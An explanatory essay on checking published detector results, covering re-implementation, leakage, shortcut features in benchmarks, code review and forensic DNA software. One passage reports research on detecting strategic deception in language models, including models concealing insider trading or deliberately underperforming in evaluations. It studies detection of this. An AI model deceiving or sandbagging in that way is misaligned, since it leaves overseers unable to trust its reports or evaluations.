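The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed. He pointed out that Weber's critics had found an error in one of Weber's computer programs. They had also found that Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his own recordings and another laboratory's when the two sets of clocks were four hours apart. These were good reasons to distrust Weber's result whether or not the waves existed. Baggerly and Coombes's evidence about shifted rows is of the same kind, because it doesn't depend on whether gene activity can predict a patient's response.

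Weber's critics also tested the instruments with electrical pulses of known strength, and Weber's did worse. He replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Collins took this as a sign that calibration only moves the argument to whether the test signal is enough like a real one.

The regress is weaker for the computation claim than it was for gravitational waves. A detector is a procedure that people designed, so anyone can work out what it should do on simple inputs. Collins also described a case with no regress, in which the builders of a type of powerful laser could test it by seeing whether it burned through concrete.

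### Finding the cause

Several causes of a mismatch leave recognisable patterns, and a checker can look for these patterns first if the authors have released their list of test items and scores.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| The two test sets have different sizes or contents | Another version of the dataset, or another treatment of duplicates | Compare the lists of files |
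| The scores agree but the metric differs | The metric package | Put both sets of scores through one package |
| The scores agree to many digits, but some decisions differ | Rounding at the threshold | List the items in dispute with their scores |
| The AUC is close to one minus the published value | Reversed labels | Swap the labels and recompute |
| The size of the gap varies widely between runs | Random seeds | Run the program more often |
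| One kind of item goes wrong in bulk | A missing preparation step or feature | Follow one such item through the program by hand |

#### Toy inputs with known answers

If none of these patterns appears, the checker can try inputs small enough to work out by hand. For a detector that adds up weights, three invented apps with two features each may be enough to test the scoring. Training is harder to check by hand, but some results are still obvious in advance. If one feature marks every positive and no negative, the program should separate the two classes perfectly. If the checker assigns all the labels at random, the AUC should be near 0.5. *The prcbench*, the documentation of a software package, describes test sets for checking metrics, with precision and recall values worked out in advance so that people can compare a tool's output with the correct curve.

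Passing such tests doesn't prove that a program handles real data correctly, which is essentially Weber's objection. A larger reference calculation comes closer to real use, but someone has to check that too. In *Getting it right without knowing the answer*, Symes, Terentyev and Vdovina describe a simulator built to spot-check commercial seismic simulations, which they had to verify before anyone could rely on it. Including toy problems in a paper may not help much either. Raff expected papers with one to be easier to reproduce, but found no significant difference.

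#### Comparison stage by stage

A detector's final figure is the result of several stages, which turn files into features, scores, decisions and then a metric. If the authors release the output of each stage, the checker can find the first one where the two programs differ. Hatton could link discrepancies to specific faults partly because he had compared the packages after every step. If there are 14 steps and a single fault whose effects persist, the checker can find the faulty step in at most four comparisons by starting in the middle and halving the range each time.

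Exchanging intermediate results gives a more direct test. If the new program catches 840 positives with its own features and 900 with the authors' features, the difference lies in how the two programs extract features. This still doesn't establish which program follows the description. But both sides can now examine a specific question instead of a difference in percentages, such as whether the program should read web addresses in an app's image files.

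Over time, such comparisons can give a whole field a reference. In computational physics, many programs calculate the properties of materials using density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics. Bowler's *Testing the reproducibility of DFT calculations* reports a comparison across 71 elements in which modern programs differed from one another by less than the experimental uncertainty. If a new program disagrees with all of them, the disagreement now needs an explanation. The established programs could still share a mistake, as the five versions of GRU4Rec did.

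#### Contact with the authors

The authors often know the missing detail. Collins found that no laboratory managed to build the laser from written descriptions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Raff's 22 successes out of 26, and the three mismatches on generated images that discussion resolved, suggest that this is largely true of software too.

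If the new program catches 900 positives only after the authors tell the checker that they also removed apps smaller than 10 kilobytes, the match supports the amended specification, but the published description is still incomplete. The checker should therefore report the figures from both before and after this clarification.

Authors may also insist that the checker made a mistake, as Potti and Nevins did, without saying what it is. The checker can then ask them to run their program on a toy input, or to predict one item's score before either side calculates it. If they refuse or don't reply, the original files may settle the question. Without those files, the checker can report the mismatch and the causes already ruled out, but can't say which program is at fault.

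## Errors that survive a perfect match

The original detector and its re-implementation can agree on every test item and still share an error in the files, the labels or the described procedure. Finding such an error takes a different kind of test, which is often much less work than re-implementing the detector.

### Clip length in video benchmarks

GenVidBench is a public collection of real and AI-generated videos that researchers use to compare detectors of generated video. In *Auditing Generalization in AI-Generated Video Detection*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a deliberately crude detector on it. Compressed video stores some frames as whole pictures and others as changes from neighbouring frames. The detector received only the counts of three types of frame in each clip, and nothing about what the pictures showed.

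The test used 27,000 clips, with 3,000 from each of seven generators and each of two collections of real video. In each round, the researchers left one generator out of training and tested on it, which is a common way to check whether a detector can recognise an unfamiliar generator's output. The average AUC was 0.998.

The three numbers worked because they reveal a clip's length. Clips in the two real collections averaged about 320 and 770 frames, while the averages for the seven generators ranged from 13 to 60. Anyone could rewrite this detector from a one-sentence description and would almost certainly get 0.998 again, with nearly identical scores on every clip. The computation claim would be true, but the detector would flag most short videos filmed on phones.

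When Cakiroglu and colleagues kept the same number of frames from every clip (12, excluding those stored as whole pictures), the AUC fell to 0.529, close to chance.

This experiment shows that clip length could inflate a score, but it doesn't show that any published score was inflated this way. Detectors that accept clips of any length could use length, but GenVidBench's own models can't, because its protocol takes a fixed number of frames from each clip. Of 20 recent papers that Cakiroglu and colleagues surveyed, only one fully applied a check against a trivial detector of this kind.

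They also trained a classifier on the features used for detection to tell the two collections of real clips apart. Features that respond only to signs of generation should give an AUC near 0.5. Features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, scored 0.852 at detecting generated video but also 0.766 at separating the real collections. WaveRep, a published detector, scored 0.996 at detection and 0.534 at separating the real collections, which is much more reassuring. Using WaveRep's underlying features directly, without its final scoring stage, raised the detection score to 0.999 but also raised the separation score to 0.777, so this version is less trustworthy despite its higher detection score.

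Cakiroglu and colleagues subtract the second AUC from the first and treat the difference as genuine signal. That seems too simple, because the two figures come from different tasks, and features that identify a clip's source may also carry real signs of generation. A high score on the real clips is more useful as a warning than as a number to subtract.

Passing these controls did not guarantee good results on other benchmarks. The score of ReStraV, another published detector, fell from 0.93 to 0.68 when it was retrained and tested on a second benchmark, AIGVDBench. On one generator in that benchmark, it scored 0.195, far worse than guessing.

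The controls were also incomplete. *Where the Real Clips Came From*, a later version of the paper with a new title, applied the frame-count detector to four collections. The detector still scored 0.633 on AIGVDBench after the researchers re-encoded all the clips in the same way and equalised their length, because the encoding software chose frame types partly according to a clip's content. The score dropped to 0.500 on all four collections only after they forced a fixed pattern of frame types and removed the shortest clips. A checker who corrects a confounded dataset should therefore rerun the trivial detector afterwards.

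### Detectors that never consult the model

Some detectors are designed for membership inference, which means determining whether a given text was in a language model's training data. This could help people find copyrighted material or exam questions in that data. The evidence has to come from the model, for example from the probability it assigns to the text.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measured how well a detector could do without using the model. If the positives (texts from the training data) and the negatives were otherwise alike, such a "blind" detector could only guess. On eight published test sets, the blind detectors beat the best reported result.

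| Test set | Measure | Best reported detector | Blind detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
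| LAION-MI (image captions) | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The positives in WikiMIA come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the negatives from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues first flagged a text if the latest date it mentioned was before 2023. This rule flagged 52.3% of the positives, more than the best reported detector did. A classifier that used all the words in the text flagged 94.7%.

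To avoid this problem, the Gutenberg set took both groups from books first published between 1850 and 1910. However, the negatives had joined Project Gutenberg later than the positives, and the site had changed its preface format in between. For instance, a web address that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Small differences like this were enough to catch 55.1% of the positives. With the book text alone, the blind detector caught 16.6%, slightly less than the best reported detector.

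The negative captions in LAION-MI had been machine-translated into English. A few of the original English captions contained stray Cyrillic letters, which the translation program rarely produced, so a caption with those letters was more likely to be a positive.

Some of the results are weaker than others. The blind detector won by less than one percentage point on three of the test sets. Two others were not public, so Das and colleagues built similar ones from the published descriptions, which makes those comparisons less direct. A blind detector's success doesn't show that the published detectors relied on dates or web addresses. Those detectors may have extracted something from the model, but these test sets provide no good evidence that they did.

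Re-implementing the best WikiMIA detector and running it on the same texts should give 43.2% again, but it would not reveal that the positives and negatives differ systematically. A blind baseline exposes such differences. A random split prevents them, and some models make one possible because they were trained on a random sample from a larger pool of text. The rest of the pool can then supply negatives that differ from the positives only by chance.

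### A cancer detector built on empty data

Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020) that traces of microbial DNA could distinguish most major types of cancer. They used samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive that covers 33 cancer types, and most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

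Their detector had several stages. Sequencing machines had broken the DNA in each sample into short fragments and read them. A program compared the fragments that did not seem human with a database of microbial genomes, and counted how many matched each of 1,993 genera, or groups of related species. The team normalized the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and trained classifiers on the result. It also released the tables of original and normalized counts, so other researchers could skip the earlier stages.

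Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reported serious errors in both tables.

#### Zeros that identified the cancer

One of the most important features for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer, was the amount of *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. None of the 79 samples of this cancer contained the virus. Normalization, however, changed 71 of those zeros to exactly 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low after normalization, so a classifier could recognise most cases of the cancer from this number alone.

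To see how far the problem went, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so no classifier could learn anything from the raw data. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalized values and ran the original team's code. The resulting classifiers for 32 cancer types had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of them had an AUC at least as high as the published versions.

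#### Human DNA counted as bacteria

The raw counts were wrong too. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues examined, an average of more than a million fragments per sample were human even though they had failed to match the standard human genome. The database of microbes did not include the human genome, but some of its thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes contained human DNA by mistake, so human fragments were matched to bacteria. In bladder cancer, the original table had an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample, and the recount found 36. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a recount of 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types, also found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

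What a checker would have discovered depends on which files the checker started from.

| Starting point | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Normalized table | A match, because the artificial values are already there |
| Raw counts | The zeros expose the fault in normalization, but the inflated counts remain |
| Sequence fragments, with the original kind of database | The same inflated counts |
| Sequence fragments, with a database that includes the human genome | Both faults become visible |

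Even a checker who goes back to the sequence fragments will miss a fault in the original choice of database if they copy it. Gihawi and colleagues tested the effect of changing the database on one bladder tumour. Using *Streptococcus* genomes alone, including unfinished ones, they found 1,434,287 matching pairs of fragments. When they added the human genome to the database, the number fell to 10,792. With finished bacterial genomes only, it fell to one.

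#### The defence and the retraction

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), citing several papers that had "independently verified or extended" their findings. Papers that started from the downloaded tables inherited the same values, so they could not provide independent support, but the team also cited a study of separate, carefully decontaminated samples.

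They also state that the normalization program never received the cancer types. Even if that is true, the normalized data could still reveal them. Suppose one laboratory processed most samples of a rare cancer, and normalization shifted every zero from that laboratory by the same amount. The shifted zeros would then mark samples of that cancer. Gihawi and colleagues did not establish exactly where the normalization went wrong, so this is only one possible explanation.

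Sepich-Poore and colleagues found that, within individual sequencing centres, raw and normalized data predicted cancer type about equally well. This is some evidence that normalization did not create the whole signal. But a comparison within one centre can't reveal an artificial difference between centres, and the raw counts were also flawed. The team then repeated its analyses with newer methods for removing human DNA and still found differences between cancers.

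This did not persuade the journal's editors to let the 2020 paper stand. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the replies and confirmed that the affected conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* reports that the original researchers argue their later work adequately addresses the concerns. Tumours may still have distinctive microbes, but the 2020 accuracy figures are not good evidence that they do.

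By 2023 more than a dozen other studies had used the released data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the data to predict survival and drug response. After the 2020 paper was retracted, they reanalysed their data with an updated method, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew their own paper (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*).

### Leakage between training and test data

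The normalized table may be a case of leakage, because information about the answer seems to have entered the features before training began. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals include only errors that somebody looked for and published, so they don't show what share of papers has leakage.

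Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail. Several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. In one of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this and other errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

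Leakage survives re-implementation if it is part of the description. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give an example in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They simulated 50 items in two equal classes, with 5,000 features that were random noise, so the true error rate of any classifier was 50%. They picked the 100 features most strongly correlated with the class labels across all 50 items, then used cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the items for testing and trains on the rest. The average error rate was 3%, because the features had been chosen using the same items that were later set aside for testing.

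If a paper describes these steps in this order, every competent programmer who follows them will get roughly 97% accuracy from noise. If the paper describes feature selection as using only the training items, but the original program used all of them, a re-implementation will get about 50% and expose the error. Whether re-implementation exposes this kind of leakage therefore depends on how accurately the paper describes the original program.

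The earlier test with random labels exposes this error if the checker shuffles the labels before the first step of the procedure and reruns everything. The procedure in the textbook example would still seem to work very well with shuffled labels. A checker who shuffles the labels only after choosing the features will remove the signal and miss the fault.

Shuffling labels item by item won't reveal duplicates that appear in both the training and the test data. Suppose 300 of the running example's 1,000 malicious test apps are near-copies of apps in the training data, and the detector catches all of them. The other 600 of its 900 detections then come from the remaining 700 apps, so its true-positive rate on unfamiliar malware is 85.7% rather than 90%. Two programs that use the same split will both produce the 90% figure. A checker has to compare the files themselves to find the duplicates,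 then either remove the copies or keep each group of related apps on one side of the split.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A frame-count detector shows what a more complex detector could exploit, but it is harder to find out what a trained detector actually exploits. The best-known attempt concerns COVID-19 detection.

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. They often took the positive images from one set of hospitals and the negative images from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained similar detectors on such data (*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, 2021). The detectors were nearly perfect on test images from the same sources as the training images, but their AUC fell to about 0.7–0.8 on images from other hospitals.

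DeGrave and his colleagues then used several methods to identify which parts of an image affected the score. The lungs mattered, but so did the edges of the picture and the letters radiographers place on a film to mark the patient's left or right side. These details differ between hospitals, so they helped to show where an image came from, which in these datasets was often enough to guess the diagnosis.

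A simpler test is to remove the part of the image that should matter. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (2021), Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni blacked out the centre of each scan, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. The results were similar to those with the full images.

DeGrave's experiment began much like a re-implementation. The researchers built new detectors similar to the published ones and trained them on public data. If they had stopped after the first test, they would have added to the apparent evidence that the method worked. They found that it didn't when they tested the detectors on images from other sources.

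The cause of a drop in performance on external data can be unclear, since the patients at the new hospitals may have milder disease. An external dataset can also contain the same shortcut. If hospitals everywhere tend to X-ray their sickest patients in bed with portable machines, a detector that responds to signs of a portable machine may do well in all of them. Testing with both external data and altered images is more informative than either test alone.

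### Labels that may not mark the thing named

The measurement claim can be very sensitive to errors in the labels. Suppose that a specialist examines 200 of the 1,000 apps labelled malicious in the running example and finds that 20 are harmless. The share of wrong labels among all 1,000 is then probably between 6% and 15%. If it is 10%, the test set contains 900 truly malicious apps and 1,100 harmless ones.

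The effect on the two rates depends on which apps are mislabeled. If the detector passed all 100, it caught every piece of real malware and had a false-positive rate of 0.9%. If it flagged all 100, it caught 88.9% of the real malware, and its false-positive rate was 10% rather than the reported 1%. The second case is quite realistic if the labels come from virus scanners that make the same mistakes as the detector. A checker who relabels apps should therefore sample flagged and unflagged apps separately.

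Relabelling works only if someone can establish the right answer, and it isn't clear that anyone can for detectors of deception by AI systems. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested one such detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The detector computes a weighted sum of numbers from inside a language model as the model responds. Its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on test sets in which the model, for example, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in an evaluation.

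Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to evaluate deception detectors. By deception they mean strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something that the system represents as false. Simple mistakes do not qualify, and it is doubtful whether role-play does. If a researcher tells a model to answer badly and it complies, its answers are false, but it may only be following an instruction. A detector that responds to such instructions, or to role-play, could separate the two classes almost perfectly without being able to detect strategic deception.

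These test sets are arguably still useful, since a detector that fails on staged lies is unlikely to work on real ones, but a good score supports only the weaker claim that the detector recognises staged deception. More varied test sets can narrow the gap between staged and real lies. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, has 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, and the lies differ in their apparent motive and subject. The existing detection techniques it tested systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model had lied. But a wider range of examples doesn't establish whether the labels are right. Smith and his co-authors consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

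Even if a re-implementation of the 2025 detector matched its scores on every response, it would not help settle this dispute, which is about what the responses are examples of.

### Whether an alert checker would notice

Rebuilding a detector still gives a careful person many chances to notice problems in the data, which is a real advantage over just reading the paper. Someone who writes code to load thousands of videos might well see that all the fakes are short. Baggerly and Coombes found duplicated samples with contradictory labels while rebuilding the Duke cancer predictors.

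These discoveries didn't depend on the match, though. The fake videos in GenVidBench are short whether or not a re-implementation reaches 0.998. Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because the cancer classifiers gave great weight to organisms that nobody had ever found in humans, including deep-sea species. They could see this in the published feature list before rebuilding anything, and they used the original code for their most telling experiment.

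Many people work with faulty data without noticing the faults. The researchers who downloaded the cancer tables were specialists, yet some highlighted microbes that live only in extreme environments without concluding that the data were bad. Clean-room rules can make people even less likely to notice. A programmer who receives prepared features may never open the raw files, and one who doesn't see the final score can't notice that it is suspiciously high.

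A checker's failure to report a problem with the data is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. If the checker in the earlier worked calculation had a 30% chance of spotting and reporting a shared error, a match without such a report would raise the probability of the measurement claim to about 93%, compared with 90% for the match alone. The evidence is stronger if the checker says what they looked for. A useful report would give the score of a trivial detector, the number of duplicates between the training and test sets, the features with the most weight, and the result of relabelling a small sample. Most of this takes a few hours, and a checker can do it before writing any of the new detector.

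## Reading the original code compared with rewriting it

If the authors have released their code, a checker can review it instead of writing a new version. Code review means reading the source code systematically to find faults and departures from the published description. The reviewer learns what the original program does, including anything the authors forgot or chose not to mention, whereas writing a new program tests whether the description leads to the reported number.

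### What a reader can see

Suppose a malware detector's feature extractor crashes on 60 of 1,000 malicious test apps, and the program silently skips them. The detector catches 846 of the remaining 940, and the paper reports a detection rate of 90%. If the crashes count as misses, the rate is 84.6%. A re-implementer whose extractor doesn't crash may get a different figure and not know why. One who uses the same extraction library and also skips whatever crashes may get 90% again. Someone reading the original code can find the line that skips an app after an error.

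Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe other practices of this kind. They say they have seen authors train on the test data, decide when to stop training by looking at the test set, and leave difficult items out of the test. Some programs also score several altered copies of each picture and combine the results, which can raise the reported score, and their papers barely mention it. These examples come from experience, so they don't show how common the practices are. A reader can spot most of them, but only if the authors released the training and tuning code as well as the finished detector.

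Code can depart from a paper's description without affecting the reported number. Suppose the original program has a hard-coded rule, added to save time, that passes any file larger than 100 megabytes without examining it. If the test set contains no such files, a faithful re-implementation can match the original on every item. In use, however, anyone could hide malware by padding the file to 101 megabytes. Someone reading the code could notice the rule, but comparing the two programs' results on the test set would not reveal it.

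### What a reader misses

Authors usually fix bugs that crash the program or produce absurd results, so the bugs that remain tend to give plausible ones. Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, roughly estimates how often such bugs lead to wrong published results. For a carefully tested analysis of 1,000 lines with one remaining error, he assumes a 10% chance that the error matters and a 50% chance that the wrong result looks plausible, which gives a 5% chance of a wrong published result. His guesses for a typical medium-sized analysis in biology make a wrong result almost certain. He calls his inputs "rank speculation", and the biology estimate is hard to reconcile with Raff's success in confirming nearly two thirds of the papers he tried, although those came from another field.

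A program or table can be heavily used without anyone examining it closely. Soergel mentions BLOSUM62, a standard table of scores for comparing proteins, whose errors went unnoticed for 15 years. He thinks code review can reduce the error rate but is "not a panacea". He wants scientists to trust a result only after they have obtained it with completely different software.

Reading code also reveals little about the data, because the line that loads the labels looks the same whether the labels are right or wrong. A trained detector's decisions depend largely on its weights, which are millions of numbers that a reader can't make much sense of. The training code shows how the authors say they obtained the weights, but a checker has to retrain the detector to see whether the code produces similar ones.

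The released code may also differ from the code behind the published result. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) had the coding agent Claude Code reproduce eleven published algorithms and then try to improve them. The public code for one of these, which finds patterns in data, found a different number of patterns than its original paper reported. Suwannik suspects that the repository isn't exactly the version that paper evaluated, but he didn't audit the agent's work line by line, so the agent could have caused the difference. Running the code exposed a discrepancy that a careful reader could have missed, so a reviewer should rerun the code before spending days reading it.

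The original code is often not public, so it can't be read. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted public code for papers at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, and the share of papers with code fell at all five in 2025.

### Experiments on reading and comparing programs

Software engineers have compared these ways of finding faults, although not on machine-learning detectors. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985), the technical report behind a well-known 1987 article, describes an experiment in which 42 students and 32 professional programmers looked for 34 faults in four small programs. Each person used three techniques, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into an account of the whole, and compared that account with the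 specification. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification. In structural testing, they chose inputs to make every statement run.

The professionals found about 1.2 more faults per program by reading than by testing, and about 1.5 more per hour, even though they mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the programs had no explanatory comments. In the first group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and both beat structural testing. In a second, smaller group, all three techniques did equally well. In a later experiment with students, repeated eight times at different sites, reading was less effective than testing. The advantage of reading seems to depend a lot on the readers and the program.

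Reading was best at finding interface faults, where one part of a program is written on a wrong assumption about another. In a detector, the feature extractor might write its columns in one order while the scoring code reads them in another. Functional testing was best at finding control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch.

The testers also reported only 70% of the faults visible in their programs' output, because they had to judge that output against a written specification. A re-implementation should reduce this loss, since a computer can compare two sets of scores without getting tired. However, readers were better at judging how many faults they had found. Their estimates correlated strongly with the actual number (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates didn't correlate with it at all.

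#### Voting and reading on the same programs

Unlike re-implementation, functional testing doesn't use a second program. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, came closer to the comparison a checker needs. They applied five techniques, including code reading, testing, and voting, to independently written versions of one program. Voting flags a version when its output differs from the others'. According to So, Lim and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, voting and functional testing found more faults than the other techniques, including reading, but the techniques tended to find different faults. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a dissertation that used the same five techniques, reports that most of the faults were found by only one technique and concludes that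 voting can't replace testing.

*A Library of Failure Regions* (Shimeall, 1991) lists the known faults in the eight versions of a battle simulation and the conditions under which each fault shows. An input must reach the faulty code, the code must produce a wrong internal value, and that value must carry through to the output. In one version, orders that become ready at the same moment take effect in the sequence they are stored, regardless of priority. The result is wrong only if that sequence conflicts with the priorities, the orders differ, and no other order overrides them. Voting can't catch this fault until a test meets all of these conditions, but a reader could find it without one. The same version rejects legitimate storms that move in certain directions. Voting would catch that as soon as a test included such a storm, but a reader might mistake the check for a sensible precaution.

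So and colleagues had three two-person teams inspect four of the student programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment. Together, the teams found 14 errors, including 10 of the 11 that voting had found in an earlier study of the same programs. They also found an error that more than a million random tests and informal reading by three people had missed. The program was supposed to calculate the slope between points *a* and *b*, but in one branch it divided by the horizontal distance from *a* to a third point, *c*. The branch runs only when *b* and *c* have nearly the same horizontal position, so the result is almost always right.

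Of the 16 known errors, one team found 13, another found seven and the third found only two, although both members of the third team had four years of industrial experience. Two teams also reported three faults in code that was correct. That "an expert reviewed the code" is therefore weak evidence without some information about how well that expert finds faults. *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, which had 59 experienced professionals test a small program, also found that people varied greatly. In the best methods, two people worked separately and then pooled their findings.

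#### Combining the two

The earlier models of programs that fail together also apply to ways of finding faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, let $\theta_A(i)$ be the chance that technique A misses fault $i$, and $\theta_B(i)$ the chance that technique B misses it. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

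$$\mathrm{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathrm{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathrm{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}[\theta_A,\theta_B].$$

Suppose that half of all faults are of a kind that re-implementation misses 20% of the time and code review misses 80% of the time, and that these rates are reversed for the other half. Either check alone misses 50% of faults. Two re-implementations both miss 34%, because the second tends to miss the same faults as the first. One re-implementation and one review both miss only 16%, less than the 25% expected if the two checks were independent.

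The rates in this example are invented, but the experiments suggest that the pattern is realistic. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a technique can find many faults but improve a program little if those faults rarely matter. One fault that changes the reported performance by six points deserves more attention than 50 that don't change it.

### Forensic software

Some of the best-documented code reviews come from criminal cases, where defendants have demanded to see the programs used against them.

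#### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner's office built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse DNA mixtures from several people. FST works like a detector whose score is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if someone else did. The office used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases. Defence teams asked for expert access to the code for over five years before a federal judge allowed a review in 2016.

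The reviewer, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the office had added after validating the program and had not disclosed. FST examines loci, positions in the genome where people have different variants. The function dropped a locus from the calculation if the variants found there in the evidence together made up at least 97% of a population's variants at that locus.

Dropping such a locus can remove important evidence in favor of someone with a rare variant that the mixture lacks, even though most people's DNA would be consistent with the mixture there. Suppose the other loci together give a ratio of 50 and this one would give 0.1. The ratios multiply, so the full result is 5, but FST would report 50.

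Reading the code revealed the function but not how much it affected results. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeanna Matthews and her colleagues measured its effect on the samples from the office's validation study. The function had dropped data in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%), and it skewed results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

A re-implementation might have exposed the problem without access to the code. A program written from the published method would have used every locus, so its ratios would have differed from FST's in many of those 104 samples. But a checker would have needed FST's result for each sample, because comparing overall error rates could easily have missed the difference. The checker would also have had to guess why the results differed, whereas Adams could identify the function responsible.

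#### The Alcotest breath tester

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether courts could rely on the Alcotest 7110, a machine that measures alcohol in a driver's breath. Experts for the defence and for the manufacturer, Dräger, examined its source code.

The defence reviewers objected to the way the program averaged sensor readings. It averaged the first two, then averaged that result with the third reading, and so on. With four readings, the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Readings equivalent to 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 have an ordinary average of 0.075, but this rule gives 0.081, which is above the legal limit of 0.08. Successive sensor readings are probably much closer together than that, so the effect would usually be small. The reviewers also wrote that the rule favours the first reading, when it actually favours the last, a mistake that a three-line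 calculation would have caught.

They had other complaints, including that the program ignored some measurement errors unless the errors occurred many times in a row. The court still found the machine generally reliable, subject to conditions. But when a driver had to give a third breath sample, the program could store the results wrongly and report an incorrect final figure. The court required a correction for this fault and set rules for handling such tests in the meantime.

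A code review can find many defects with very different consequences. The fault with the third sample mattered because someone could describe when it would happen and how it would affect the result. Complaints about programming style were much weaker evidence that any driver's reading was wrong.

#### TrueAllele and the case for validation alone

In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, the defence asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial program that analyses DNA mixtures. Mark Perlin, who founded the company behind it, replied that people can judge the program's reliability without reading the code. Laboratories had run more than 30 validation studies, many on mixtures with known contributors. The program had about 170,000 lines of code, and at ten lines an hour a reviewer would need eight and a half years to read them.

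A validation study tests the whole system, so it should reveal a bug that often implicates the wrong people, even if nobody can find the line responsible. It also measures how often errors occur, which code review cannot do. If a program made no false inclusions in 10,000 independent comparisons, its false inclusion rate for similar samples would probably be below about 3 in 10,000.

But such studies provide evidence only about the versions and kinds of sample they tested. FST had passed a validation study before its developers added the function that dropped data. A scientist who mixes DNA from three known people knows who contributed, but has no independent way of knowing whether the correct likelihood ratio for one of them is a thousand or a million. Validation can show that the ratios usually favor the correct hypothesis and are roughly calibrated. It is much less informative about a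 single ratio from an unusual sample, which may be all that matters in a trial. Reviewers can start with the parts of the code that discard data or handle exceptions, and don't have to read every line.

In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the company that makes TrueAllele to give the defence access to the program's code under a protective order. The court was concerned, among other things, about how independent the validation studies were. It ruled on a defendant's right to test the evidence and did not find that TrueAllele was faulty.

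Comparing the program with a rival can raise doubts but may not resolve them. In 2023, William Thompson described a federal case in which TrueAllele and another program, STRmix, analysed the same small DNA sample. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the suspect not being a contributor. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the suspect being one, depending on the reference population. The two programs use different statistical models, so neither is a re-implementation of the other, and they could disagree even if both were free of coding errors. Explaining the disagreement required examining their assumptions and settings.

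### A failed reconstruction and a spreadsheet

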